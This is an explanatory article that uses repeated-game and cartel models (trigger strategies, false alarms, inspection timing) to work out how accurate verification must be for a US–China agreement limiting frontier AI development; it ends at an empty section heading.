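# Minimum monitoring accuracy for mutual AI restraint: what repeated-game models imply

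## The basic model: how a repeated game yields a minimum detection probability

Two states competing in artificial intelligence could agree to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. No court or police force can make states keep such an agreement, so it lasts only while each state expects to do better by keeping it than by secretly breaking it. A state has less to gain from a violation if it expects inspectors to discover it and the other side to respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, can be used to work out how accurate the monitoring must be. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can react to what happened earlier. Under certain assumptions, this model yields a minimum detection probability, which is the lowest chance of catching a violation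 at which both sides still prefer to comply.

### Restraint and the temptation to cheat

Proposals differ in what the two sides would limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training. The training limits are set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and verification relies on tracking AI chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that each side place human auditors inside the other's frontier laboratories, where they could enforce finer-grained limits. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends a preparatory step in which the US government would use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare verification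 measures. Two terms are enough to model all of these schemes: mutual restraint, in which both sides keep the agreed limit, and a secret advance, in which one side covertly breaks it while the other keeps it.

Secretly training a stronger model is attractive when a rival is holding back, because it gives a state a lead it could not count on in an open race. In an open race, both sides spend heavily and neither may gain much ground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says governments need a way to check compliance, rather than relying on goodwill, because some actors may see a strategic benefit in a violation. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained.

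The same reasoning now appears in legal and policy debate. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the law and security site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. Their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. In a repeated game with the payoffs described below, the first claim depends on the second, because restraint is rational for each state only if the audits would catch enough violations. The share they must catch depends on what each state would gain by cheating and how much it cares about the future.

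Sceptics see the rival differently. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, faults recent US strategy documents for neglecting China's revisionist aims and dismisses the official hope of a peace that both countries could accept. In the model, this is largely a disagreement about payoffs. A state that places a very high value on overtaking its competitor is harder to deter, so an agreement with it needs closer monitoring, and it may be that no level of monitoring would suffice.

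### The four payoffs

The model divides time into periods, which could be months or years. In each period, each side decides whether to keep or break the limit, without seeing the other's decision. Each side then receives one of four payoffs, shown here for one side, with simple example numbers.

| | The rival keeps the limit | The rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| This side keeps the limit | C = 3 (mutual restraint) | S = 0 (holding back while the rival advances) |
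| This side breaks the limit | T = 5 (secret advance) | R = 1 (open race) |

The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any country's interests. Each payoff sums up everything a government cares about in one period: security, economic growth, the risk of an AI accident. C is net of the costs of restraint itself, such as the useful systems that nobody builds and the sensitive information that inspectors see. (Textbooks often use R for the "reward" of mutual cooperation. Here R stands for the race.)

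The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > C > R > S. Suppose the two sides play it only once. If the rival keeps the limit, a government gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival breaks the limit, a government gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Breaking the limit is better in both cases, so two rational governments end up in a race that gives each of them 1, when mutual restraint would have given each of them 3. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins its analysis of the US–China competition with a one-period game of this kind, in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The paper then adds repetition and other factors.

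The order of the payoffs is an assumption, and writers on an AI pause dispute it. *The Selfish Moratorium* accepts that critics of a pause are in effect describing a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing is not always the dominant strategy and that under certain conditions a moratorium serves a state's own interest. If a government feared advanced AI so much that C exceeded T, it would not want to cheat on a rival that complied, and monitoring would serve only to reassure it that the rival was complying. In the discussion of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, its author points out that both sides prefer racing together to pausing together if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and the risk of catastrophe is very low. R then exceeds C, and there is no agreement worth monitoring. A minimum detection probability matters between these cases, where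 both sides want the agreement but would also like to cheat on it.

### How the future can hold an agreement together

Repetition changes the result because a side that violates the agreement today can be punished for it later. This deters violations only if there is always a later period. If both sides know which period is the last, nothing deters cheating in that period, so both will race in it whatever happened before. Neither side then has a reason to comply in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An agreement with a fixed and final end date has this weakness, so the standard model assumes that the game has no known last period.

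Governments care less about later periods than about the present one. The discount factor, δ (delta), expresses this as a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one period from now counts δ times as much as the same payoff today, a payoff two periods from now counts δ² times as much, and so on. A constant payoff of C in every period is worth C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, permanent restraint in the example is worth 3/0.1 = 30 and a permanent race is worth 1/0.1 = 10.

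A trigger strategy links the periods by having each side comply until an alarm reports a violation, and then race. In the permanent version, called the grim trigger, the race never ends. The threat to race is credible because each side does better by racing if the other races (R is greater than S).

Suppose first that monitoring is perfect: every violation produces an alarm, which both sides see at the end of the period, and the race starts in the next one. A side that cheats receives T once and R from then on. Complying is at least as good when

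C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

In the example the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Two governments that give the next period at least half the weight of the present one can sustain restraint through a self-enforcing agreement, meaning one that needs no outside enforcer. Even with perfect monitoring, a violator still gets one full period of advantage before the other side reacts.

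This condition is a special case of the folk theorem. Under this theorem, if players are patient enough, a repeated game can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows only that restraint is possible.

The same limit applies to every threshold derived from such models. When the threshold is met, neither side has a reason to leave an agreement that both expect to hold. Meeting it does not create that expectation, and experiments are needed to test whether people then cooperate.

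### When monitoring misses some violations

Real monitoring would miss some violations. Let p be the detection probability, the chance per period that a violation triggers an alarm, and assume for now that honest behaviour never triggers one. Assume also that the complying side has no other way to notice a violation, since losses it could see at once would serve as an alarm.

Take a side that considers cheating for one period and complying afterwards. It receives T now. With probability p the alarm sounds and the race begins, which is worth R/(1 − δ) from the next period on. With probability 1 − p nobody notices and restraint continues, which is worth C/(1 − δ). Complying throughout is at least as good when

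C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[pR + (1 − p)C]/(1 − δ).

The term in square brackets equals C − p(C − R), so multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives

C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δC − δp(C − R).

Moving the terms with C and T to one side leaves

δp(C − R) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C).

The left side measures the expected loss from a return to racing and the right side the immediate gain from cheating, each on the same scale. Dividing by δ(C − R) isolates the detection probability:

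p ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ, where g = (T − C)/(C − R).

The temptation ratio, g, is the gain from cheating divided by the loss per period from a return to racing. In the example, g = 2/2 = 1. The required accuracy rises in proportion to g. If a government comes to see an open race as more dangerous, and its view of the other payoffs is unchanged, g falls and less accurate monitoring is enough to deter it.

A violator may of course plan to cheat for as long as it can. Let W be the value of cheating in every period until the alarm sounds. The violator receives T now, and afterwards it either faces the race or stands exactly where it stood before:

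W = T + δ[pR/(1 − δ) + (1 − p)W].

Solving for W gives

W = [T + δpR/(1 − δ)]/[1 − δ(1 − p)].

The requirement that C/(1 − δ) be at least W becomes C(1 − δ + δp) ≥ (1 − δ)T + δpR, which rearranges to δp(C − R) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C), the same inequality as before. The condition doesn't change because a violator who escapes detection faces the same choice again, with the same odds and payoffs, so a second violation is not worth the risk if the first was not.

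The two plans differ in value away from the threshold. At δ = 0.9, where complying is worth 30, a detection probability of 5% makes a single violation worth 31.1 and continued cheating worth 37.6. At 20%, they are worth 28.4 and 24.3. If monitoring falls somewhat short of the threshold, a party therefore has reason to keep cheating, not just to lapse occasionally.

This calculation assumes that the violator returns to the same position after each undetected period. If one undetected violation could produce a decisive lead and end the contest, there would be no later periods in which to catch the violator, and we would need a different calculation.

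### The running example

With T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is (1 − δ)/δ. The middle column below gives its value for several discount factors. The columns on either side change only T, to 4 and to 7, which makes the temptation ratio 0.5 and 2.

| Discount factor δ | Minimum p if g = 0.5 | Minimum p if g = 1 (running example) | Minimum p if g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3% | 5% | 11% |
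| 0.9 | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 43% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 67% | no accuracy is enough |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | no accuracy is enough |

In the running example, restraint needs perfect detection at δ = 0.5. At lower values of δ, the required probability exceeds 100%, so no level of accuracy is enough. When governments care so little about the future, sustaining an agreement would require some other change, such as a smaller gain from cheating or a faster response.

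The minimum detection probability at δ = 0.9 is only 11% because the penalty is large relative to the gain from cheating. A side that cheats for one period gains 2. If racing resumes, it loses 2 in every later period, and with δ = 0.9 those losses have a present value of 18. A one-in-nine chance of losing 18 is enough to cancel a certain gain of 2. Inspectors with that accuracy would deter a patient government, but they would need nine periods on average to catch one that kept cheating anyway, which is nine years if each period is a year.

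The low figure also depends on the race being permanent. If the two sides raced for only ten periods after an alarm and then returned to restraint, the minimum detection probability at δ = 0.9 would rise from 11% to 17%. With a five-period race, it would be 27%. Permanent racing gives the lowest threshold because it is the harshest response available in this game. It would be a poor choice if false alarms were possible, since a single one would end the agreement permanently.

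### What the discount factor stands for between states

For an investor, δ might reflect an interest rate, but for a government it combines several factors. One is ordinary impatience, the preference for a benefit this year over the same benefit next year.

A leader who expects to leave office soon may also give little weight to a race that would begin under a successor, and the successor may abandon the agreement for reasons unrelated to compliance. More generally, the relationship that gives the agreement its value can end through a war over something else, the collapse of one of the parties, or a technical change that makes the agreed limit irrelevant. If a government thinks this is likely, it has less reason to comply now, because past compliance earns nothing once the relationship ends.

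The model handles these possibilities by multiplication. Suppose a government gives next year's payoffs 95% of the weight of this year's, and sees a 10% chance each year that the agreement will end for outside reasons. Its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the threshold in the running example is about 17%. If the chance of such an ending rises to 30%, δ falls to 0.665 and the threshold to be met rises to about 50%. The government has not become any more impatient, and the gain from cheating is the same, but the inspectors now have to be about three times as likely to catch a violation. (What follows after the ending drops out of the comparison, provided it does not depend on who cheated earlier.)

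The two sides may have different δs or payoffs, so each side has its own threshold that monitoring of it must meet. If one government's δ is 0.9 and the other's is 0.7, with payoffs as in the example, an 11% chance of detecting violations is enough to deter the first, but deterring the second requires 43%. Reciprocal inspections of equal quality would therefore need to reach 43%. Negotiators would have difficulty setting this figure because nobody can observe a foreign government's discount factor, and a government has reasons to appear more patient than it is.

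The figures are also for a particular period. A detection probability of 11% per year is a much weaker standard than 11% per month, and δ must cover the same period as p.

### The payoff that is missing from the formula

The formula for the minimum p contains T, C and R but not S, the payoff of a side that holds back while its rival advances. S must be lower than R for the threat to race to be credible, but how much lower does not affect the minimum p. This is because the formula compares a potential violator's payoff from complying with its payoff from cheating, and only the victim of a violation receives S.

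Suppose S in the running example were −100 instead of 0. At δ = 0.9 the threshold would still be 11%. At that accuracy, a rival that cheated anyway would do so for nine periods on average before an alarm. Ignoring discounting, the complying side would lose 27 over those periods relative to mutual restraint if S were 0, and 927 if S were −100. The same level of monitoring deters a rational rival equally well in both cases, but if the rival turns out not to be rational, the loss is more than thirty times as large when S is −100.

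A government deciding whether to sign has good reason to consider S. It may doubt its estimates of the other side's payoffs and patience, or suspect that a faction within the rival state will act on its own. It could then reasonably ask for a detection probability well above 11%. How far above depends on how likely it thinks a violation is and how quickly it could recover from one, and the deterrence condition includes neither quantity.

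## The cartel model: when honest behaviour can set off an alarm

The basic threshold assumes that an alarm always means a violation. But a data centre running a permitted workload may draw power in much the same pattern as one training a prohibited model, and a clerk's mistake can make a shipment of chips seem to disappear. If false alarms are possible, a trigger strategy will sometimes start a race between two sides that have both kept the agreement. Economists worked out the consequences in the 1980s while studying cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high.

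### Price wars without cheating

Each member of a cartel agrees to hold back its output, and each could earn more by secretly producing extra. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examined how such a cartel could police itself when demand is uncertain. In the model, a firm knows its own output and sees the market price, but cannot see how much the others produce. The price depends on total output and on random changes in demand, which no firm observes. A low price may therefore mean that a firm overproduced, or only that demand fell.

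The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its restricted share. When the price falls below it, all of them switch to the larger output they would choose without an agreement. They keep to that output for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does, and then return to restraint.

A firm that produced slightly more than its share would earn more today, but it would also raise the chance of a price war in which everyone's profits fall. The cartel holds if, at the agreed output, the expected loss from that extra risk just offsets the extra profit. Green and Porter find that in this equilibrium "no firm ever defects from the cartel", yet price wars recur because demand is sometimes low.

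Each firm can infer that a low price came from weak demand, since it knows the others had no reason to cheat. The firms fight the price war anyway, because if the cartel ignored low prices, its members would have no reason to restrict output afterwards. No firm gains by staying out of the war, because once the others have raised their output, its best response is to raise its own.

In a numerical example in the paper's appendix, firms see prices weekly, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger when every firm complies, and each price war lasts ten weeks. Cooperation then lasts 40 weeks on average between wars, so the industry spends a fifth of its time in price wars even though no firm has cheated.

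### The railway cartel of the 1880s

The best-known test of the theory uses records of the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel that set rates for carrying grain by rail from Chicago to the East Coast when cartels were still legal in the United States. A consultant named Albert Fink organised the cartel, which began with three railways. According to a lecture by the MIT economist Ellison, Fink employed people to count the wagons leaving Chicago, so the railways knew how much grain each of them carried, but they could not see secret discounts to shippers. In the model, by contrast, firms see the price but not each other's output. The difficulty was similar, because a railway with unusually heavy traffic might have cut its rate or might just have had a good week.

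Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether the cartel's prices switched between cooperative and price-war levels, using 328 weeks of data from January 1880 to April 1886. Since prices also move with demand and costs, Porter estimated a demand equation and a pricing equation together. Winter ice on the Great Lakes helped to separate the two equations. Ships carried grain more cheaply than trains, so demand for rail transport rose each year when the lakes closed, for reasons unrelated to how the railways were behaving towards each other.

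Porter identified the price wars from press reports and with a statistical method that inferred them from prices and quantities. With the statistical method, rates were 72% higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars, after allowing for the other factors in the pricing equation. Porter rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in prices and quantities. Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, put the share of weeks at war at about 28%. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, count 246 cooperative weeks in Porter's estimates, which leaves 25% at war, and 203 in the press reports, which leaves 38%.

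A cartel that kept breaking down and reforming could leave a similar record of two pricing regimes, so that record does not establish that the wars worked as Green and Porter describe. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) therefore examined what preceded the wars and found some support for their theory. In the estimates Ellison presents in the lecture, a week of cooperation had a 97% chance of being followed by another, while a week of war had only a 7% chance of being followed by cooperation. These figures imply that, on average, a war began after about 38 weeks of cooperation and lasted 14 or 15 weeks.

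The evidence that price wars deterred cheating is weaker. An unusually large market share for one railway made a price war only a few percentage points more likely, too little to make cheating unprofitable. Fink may have been too slow to declare price wars, or may have used a better signal that the data do not capture. Ellison also found signs of secret price cuts, which the pure form of the theory rules out. Mariuzzo and Walsh added data from the grain markets and found that unexpected changes in New York grain prices, rather than unusual market shares, set off the unstable periods.

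The railway record therefore supports the model's predictions that outside shocks can start price wars and that cooperation can resume after repeated wars. It is less clear whether the wars deterred the railways from cheating. Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* studied the records of a bromine cartel from 1885 to 1914 and found that the discount rate and the information available to members mattered for its success, as repeated-game models predict. However, imperfect monitoring was only one of several causes of the cartel's price wars.

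### The threshold with false alarms

In an agreement to restrain AI development, inspection findings take the place of the market price. Let q be the false alarm probability, the chance per period that an alarm sounds even though both sides comply. Suppose both sides see every alarm, and any alarm starts a permanent race.

False alarms reduce the value of complying. Call this value V. A side that complies receives C now, and in the next period it faces a permanent race with probability q and the same situation as before with probability 1 − q:

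V = C + δ[qR/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)V].

Let X be the amount by which V exceeds the value of a permanent race, so X = V − R/(1 − δ). Substituting this into the equation gives

X = (C − R)/(1 − δ + δq).

X is what a side loses when an alarm sounds. By cheating for one period, it gains T − C and raises the chance of that loss from q to the detection probability, p. Complying is at least as good when

δ(p − q)X ≥ T − C.

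Inserting X and rearranging gives the new minimum:

p ≥ (1 + g)q + g(1 − δ)/δ.

The last term is the basic threshold. False alarms add (1 + g)q to it, for two reasons. The q arises because a side that complies may still be punished, so only the difference between p and q deters cheating. The gq arises because an agreement that may collapse by accident is worth less, so a side that cheats has less to lose.

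In the running example, the temptation ratio g is 1, so each percentage point of false alarms adds two points to the required detection probability. With δ = 0.9, raising q from 0 to 5% raises the minimum from 11% to 21%. If g were 2, the minimum would rise from 22% to 37%. Even if inspectors meet the threshold and both sides comply, a 5% false-alarm rate means the agreement lasts only 20 periods on average.

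As δ approaches 1, the basic threshold falls towards zero, but the minimum p falls only to (1 + g)q. An alarm must therefore be more than 1 + g times as likely under a violation as under compliance, however much the two sides care about the future.

The same formula gives the highest tolerable false alarm probability for a known level of detection:

q ≤ [p − g(1 − δ)/δ]/(1 + g).

In the running example, if inspectors catch half of all violations each period, deterrence would still work with a false alarm probability of up to 19%. At 19%, however, even an agreement that no one violated would last only about five periods on average.

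A detection probability means little without the false alarm probability. In a study of arms control, *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) points out that a government could achieve perfect detection by accusing the other side whatever the evidence, but the treaty would collapse. O'Neill proposes describing a verification system by a curve that shows the detection probability available at each false alarm probability. If inspectors demand less evidence before they sound an alarm, both probabilities rise.

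The threshold is a straight line on the same graph. It starts at g(1 − δ)/δ on the detection axis and rises by 1 + g for every unit of q. A verification system can deter cheating if part of its curve lies on or above the line, and the inspectors then need to choose a standard of evidence from that part. They would normally prefer the one with the lowest q, since false alarms harm both sides even when nobody cheats.

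### Ending the race after a fixed time

Green and Porter's cartel members return to restraint after a fixed number of periods. Two states could do the same by racing for L periods after an alarm and then resuming the agreement. The loss caused by an alarm is then (1 − δ^L)X, because the later periods of restraint are no longer at stake. X itself is larger, since false alarms do less damage:

X = (C − R)/[1 − δ + δq(1 − δ^L)].

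The deterrence condition becomes δ(p − q)(1 − δ^L)X ≥ T − C, which rearranges to

p ≥ (1 + g)q + g(1 − δ)/[δ(1 − δ^L)].

The last term measures the downside of forgiveness and grows as L gets smaller. The table uses the running example with δ = 0.9 and q = 5%. For comparison, permanent restraint without false alarms is worth 30, and a permanent race is worth 10.

| Race after an alarm | Minimum p | Value of the agreement to a side that complies | Long-run share of periods spent racing if both comply |
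|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 68% | 28.4 | 9% |
| 5 periods | 37% | 26.9 | 20% |
| 10 periods | 27% | 25.5 | 33% |
| 20 periods | 23% | 24.3 | 50% |
| Permanent | 21% | 23.8 | 100% |

Shortening the race from permanent to five periods raises the value of the agreement from 23.8 to 26.9, but it also raises the minimum detection probability from 21% to 37%. A one-period race would be too small a punishment to deter cheating, even with perfect detection. The best choice is the shortest race that deters cheating at the detection probability inspectors can achieve. If they can reach 40%, five periods is enough, and a longer race would only increase the losses from false alarms.

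Negotiators could also reduce the temptation to cheat. Green and Porter note that the most profitable cartel of this kind does not restrict output as tightly as a monopoly would. It gives up some profit in normal periods to make price wars rarer or shorter. A somewhat looser limit on AI development might have a similar effect if it reduced the gain from a secret advance by a larger proportion than it reduced the benefit of restraint over racing. The temptation ratio would then fall, which would lower both parts of the threshold.

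The calculation assumes that a race can stop on schedule and leave the two sides where they were before. Cartel members can restore their old prices in a week, but after five periods of racing, states may have more capable AI systems that they cannot easily give up, and one side may be ahead. Green and Porter also assume that the industry is stable over time, and they call the direct applicability of their model "severely limited". AI development fits that assumption poorly, so the table shows how the quantities depend on each other but is not a forecast.

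### Responding to an alarm that is probably false

If the threshold is met and both sides are rational, neither cheats, so every alarm is false. The agreement still depends on both sides responding to alarms. Responding is easier for a cartel than for governments, which have to explain to their officials and voters why they are abandoning an agreement that the other side has probably kept.

How likely a violation is after an alarm depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. Suppose the detection probability is 37% and the false alarm probability is 5%. An alarm would then raise a government's estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating from 5% to 28%, or from 1% to only 7%.

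O'Neill shows that better verification can increase this kind of ambiguity. It makes suspicious findings more reliable, but it also makes cheating less attractive. A government that receives such a finding may therefore reasonably doubt that its rival cheated and suspect an instrument error instead. O'Neill argues that this doubt is not a defect, because it comes from the system's greater power to deter. In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials called for verification that left as little ambiguity as possible, which O'Neill thought was the wrong standard.

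This reasoning is in tension with the trigger strategy. In O'Neill's model, the inspecting government weighs the evidence and the consequences of an accusation, and may decide to do nothing. If a rival expects no response to any alarm, it has no reason to comply. The two sides could address this by agreeing in advance which findings will suspend the limits and for how long. The suspension would then follow automatically, without either government having to declare the other guilty.

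The same kind of uncertainty appears in work on arms races. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the difficulties for states that want to reduce an arms race. In a 1990 book, Downs and Rocke applied trigger strategies under uncertainty to arms control. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, an earlier article, describes how states can influence each other's policies through their behaviour, with little formal diplomacy. A government might respond to a suspected build-up by expanding its own forces, and return to restraint when the other side does.

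A tacit exchange of this kind is vulnerable to false alarms that only one side sees. If a government starts racing because of a secret intelligence report, its rival sees an unprovoked violation and may retaliate. The firms in Green and Porter's model avoid this problem because their monitoring is public. They all observe the same price, so they all know when a price war starts and ends. Secret intelligence is private monitoring, because each side sees only its own findings. The formulas above apply only if both sides see the alarms. Green and Porter thought a scheme like the one in their model would more naturally come from an explicit agreement, because its members have to coordinate so closely.

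### Waiting for more evidence

A trigger strategy that responds to every alarm treats each period separately. With a false alarm probability of 5% per period, two honest sides have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 periods. In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players instead keep cooperating until a statistical test finds the whole record hard to reconcile with compliance, and then punish permanently. The paper compares this to anti-doping programmes that follow an athlete's blood values over time.

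The test uses a running score that starts at 1. Findings that are more likely under a violation raise the score, and findings that are more likely under compliance lower it. The score is calculated so that it does not rise on average while a side complies. Ville's inequality then guarantees that a complying side's score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the agreement lasts.

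With the probabilities used above, a suspicious finding would multiply the score by 0.37/0.05 = 7.4, and a clean inspection would multiply it by 0.63/0.95 = 0.66. One suspicious finding would not be enough to start a race, but two within the first four inspections would. If a side cheated in every period, the score would take about eight periods on average to reach 20, compared with fewer than three periods to start the race if the first suspicious finding were enough.

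This delay makes deterrence harder. Capitaine and colleagues show that cooperation can hold if players are patient enough relative to the expected detection time. In the running example, with δ = 0.9 and each side having at most a 5% chance of ever being punished for a violation it did not commit, their condition requires detection within about five periods on average. The eight periods in the illustration would not meet this condition, so the inspectors would need more informative findings to satisfy it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so somewhat slower detection might also work.

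The guarantee also covers only violators who cheat in the same way throughout, so a state that varied its behaviour to keep the score low could fall outside it. Capitaine and colleagues offer another version that tests the record in separate blocks. This deters changing patterns of cheating, but it no longer limits the chance of a false punishment over the life of the agreement. In both versions the uncertainty comes from players who deliberately randomise their actions, while errors in an AI inspection would come from instruments and incomplete access. A running score can be used for either source of uncertainty, provided the inspectors know how often honest behaviour produces each kind of finding. For a new type of inspection, they would first have to measure this.

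### Why false alarms discourage joining

A state that always complies still loses from false alarms, and it will consider this before signing. In the running example, an agreement without false alarms is worth 20 more than a permanent race. With q = 5% and permanent punishment, the advantage falls to 13.8. Suppose joining lowers a government's payoff by 15, because it has to dismantle hardware and reveal sensitive information to inspectors. It would join the first agreement and refuse the second, even if it did not intend to cheat. If the punishment is a five-period race, the advantage is 16.9, and the government would join, provided the inspectors could reach the higher detection probability.

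Harsher penalties make this problem worse. Suppose that each alarm leads to a penalty F, such as trade sanctions, while the agreement continues. If the penalty is immediate, a side complies when C − qF ≥ T − pF, so F must be at least (T − C)/(p − q). It prefers the agreement to an open race when C − qF ≥ R, so F can be at most (C − R)/q. With p = 37% and q = 5%, any penalty between 6.25 and 40 satisfies both conditions. If q is 20%, no penalty does, because deterrence requires at least 11.8 and a state that intends to comply would accept at most 10.

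No penalty can then achieve both aims. The two limits on F are compatible only if p ≥ (1 + g)q, the same minimum the earlier formula gave when both sides were extremely patient. Below that level, the parties need better inspections or a smaller temptation to cheat. Better detection and fewer false alarms both widen the range of workable penalties, but only fewer false alarms reduce a compliant state's expected loss under a given penalty.

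## The partnership model: how often reports should arrive

One remedy for inspections that miss many violations is to hold them more often, which gives a violator less time to profit before the other side reacts. But each report then rests on less evidence, and there are more chances for a false alarm when both sides are honest. Economists have studied this trade-off in models of business partnerships and cartels, and arms control analysts have developed a separate theory of when inspectors should visit.

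### Inspecting more often

In the running example, with an annual discount factor of 0.9, a temptation ratio of 1 and no false alarms, yearly inspections must each catch a violation 11% of the time. For half-yearly inspections, the discount factor per period is √0.9, or about 0.95, and the same formula gives 5.4%. The temptation ratio does not change, because halving the period halves both the gain from cheating and the loss from racing.

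Halving the interval between inspections roughly halves the accuracy each one needs, so the total chance of detection over a year hardly changes. At the minimum accuracy, a government that cheated all year would have an 11% chance of being caught with one yearly inspection, 10.5% with two half-yearly ones and 10.1% with twelve monthly ones. If false alarms were impossible, negotiators could choose freely between a few thorough inspections and many weak ones.

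Frequency matters more for an impatient government. At an annual discount factor of 0.5, a yearly inspection has to catch every violation. With half-yearly inspections, each needs to catch only 41% of violations, or 66% together over the year, because the response can begin after six months instead of twelve.

### When the response is slow

After a finding, the other side may need time to confirm it, decide what to do and restart its own programme. Suppose that findings about a continuing violation arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year, and that the response then takes ℓ years. The violator receives T per year until the response and R per year afterwards. Let r be the continuous discount rate; an annual discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to r = 0.105.

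A payoff of 1 at the moment of the response is worth, on average, e^(−rℓ)·λ/(λ + r) today. The first factor discounts the fixed delay and the second discounts the random wait for a finding. Cheating is then worth

[T − (T − R)·e^(−rℓ)·λ/(λ + r)]/r,

and permanent restraint is worth C/r. Complying is at least as good when

e^(−rℓ)·λ/(λ + r) ≥ κ, where κ = (T − C)/(T − R).

The fraction κ (kappa) is the one-gamble threshold, the lowest chance of being caught in time that makes a single all-or-nothing secret advance worth no more than restraint. In the running example, κ = 0.5.

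| Delay after a finding | Minimum λ per year | Average wait for a finding | Average time until the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 9.5 years | 9.5 years |
| 2 years | 0.17 | 5.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 4 years | 0.34 | 3.0 years | 7.0 years |
| 6 years | 1.7 | 0.6 years | 6.6 years |
| More than 6.6 years | no rate is enough | – | – |

Beyond about 6.6 years, even immediate discovery would not deter cheating, because the violator would keep its advantage for too long. If T were 7 instead of 5, the limit would be 3.8 years. These limits assume that the yearly gain from cheating stays constant, but growing computing power could shorten the time available for a response.

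A delay also makes long violations more attractive than short ones. Once a finding has reached the other side, the race will follow anyway, so further cheating before it starts adds no risk. With a two-year delay, a rate of 0.13 would deter a government from cheating briefly, but deterring one that would keep cheating requires a rate of 0.17. In the basic model, where the response came in the next period, the same accuracy deterred both.

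### Patience, period length and reporting lag

A shorter interval between reports can mean that the two sides reconsider their choices more often or that they learn the results of past inspections sooner. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) separates these two changes from a third, a fall in the interest rate, which makes the players more patient. In its model, partners repeatedly choose their actions and receive only imperfect information about what the others did.

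If monitoring is perfect, all three changes have the same effect. Restraint then requires δ ≥ κ, as in the basic model, and δ depends only on the product of the interest rate and the period length. Halving either raises δ by the same amount.

Under imperfect monitoring, Pearce and colleagues found that a lower interest rate always increases the possibilities for cooperation, but shorter periods and faster reporting always reduce them when the interest rate is small. A patient player cares little about a few extra months of undetected cheating, so faster reactions add little deterrence, and having less evidence for each decision matters more.

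The cost of weak evidence has a simple formula. As with the penalties in the cartel model, the smallest loss from an alarm that deters cheating is Z = (T − C)/(p − q). Here a race imposes that loss. A side that complies still faces a false alarm with probability q, so its expected loss in each period is

qZ = (T − C)/(p/q − 1).

The likelihood ratio p/q measures how many times more likely an alarm is when a side cheats than when it complies. With p = 37% and q = 5%, the ratio is 7.4 and the loss is 0.31 per period, so restraint is worth 2.69 instead of 3. Pearce and colleagues showed that if the sides respond to each period's evidence separately, no symmetric equilibrium (one in which both sides always bear the same consequences) can do better.

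The discount factor does not appear in the formula. A more patient government fears a race of a given length more, so a shorter race is enough to deter it, but the expected loss from errors stays the same. Once governments are patient enough to meet the threshold, only more informative evidence or a smaller gain from cheating reduces that loss.

### Holding findings back

The two sides can reduce the harm from errors by judging several findings together. Suppose inspections are monthly, with the same probabilities of 37% and 5%, and the annual discount factor is still 0.9. If the sides respond to each finding separately, the shortest race that deters cheating lasts about four months, and two honest sides start a race every 20 months on average.

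Now suppose that the inspectors report only every two months, and that the sides race only if both months' findings were suspicious. The chance of a race is 0.25% if both sides comply and 1.85% if one side cheats in one of the months, so the ratio is again 7.4. But a single threatened race now deters cheating in both months, so the two sides incur the loss from errors once every two months instead of once a month. The average loss falls from 0.31 to about 0.16 per month.

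However, because a double finding is so rare, the race would have to be much longer, lasting almost nine years, although an honest pair would start one by mistake only about once in 67 years. Waiting for three suspicious findings in a row would not work, because one month of cheating would add so little to the chance of getting three that even a permanent race would not deter it.

The inspectors must also keep the first month's finding secret. If both governments knew it was clean, each could cheat safely in the second month, because no race could follow in this two-month block. A joint inspectorate might be able to do this, but governments would also have their own intelligence. They would have to accept that the inspectorate might withhold a suspicious finding from them for a month. That delay would be minor if a response could wait for years, but serious if it had to come within weeks.

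### Rare events and noisy measurements

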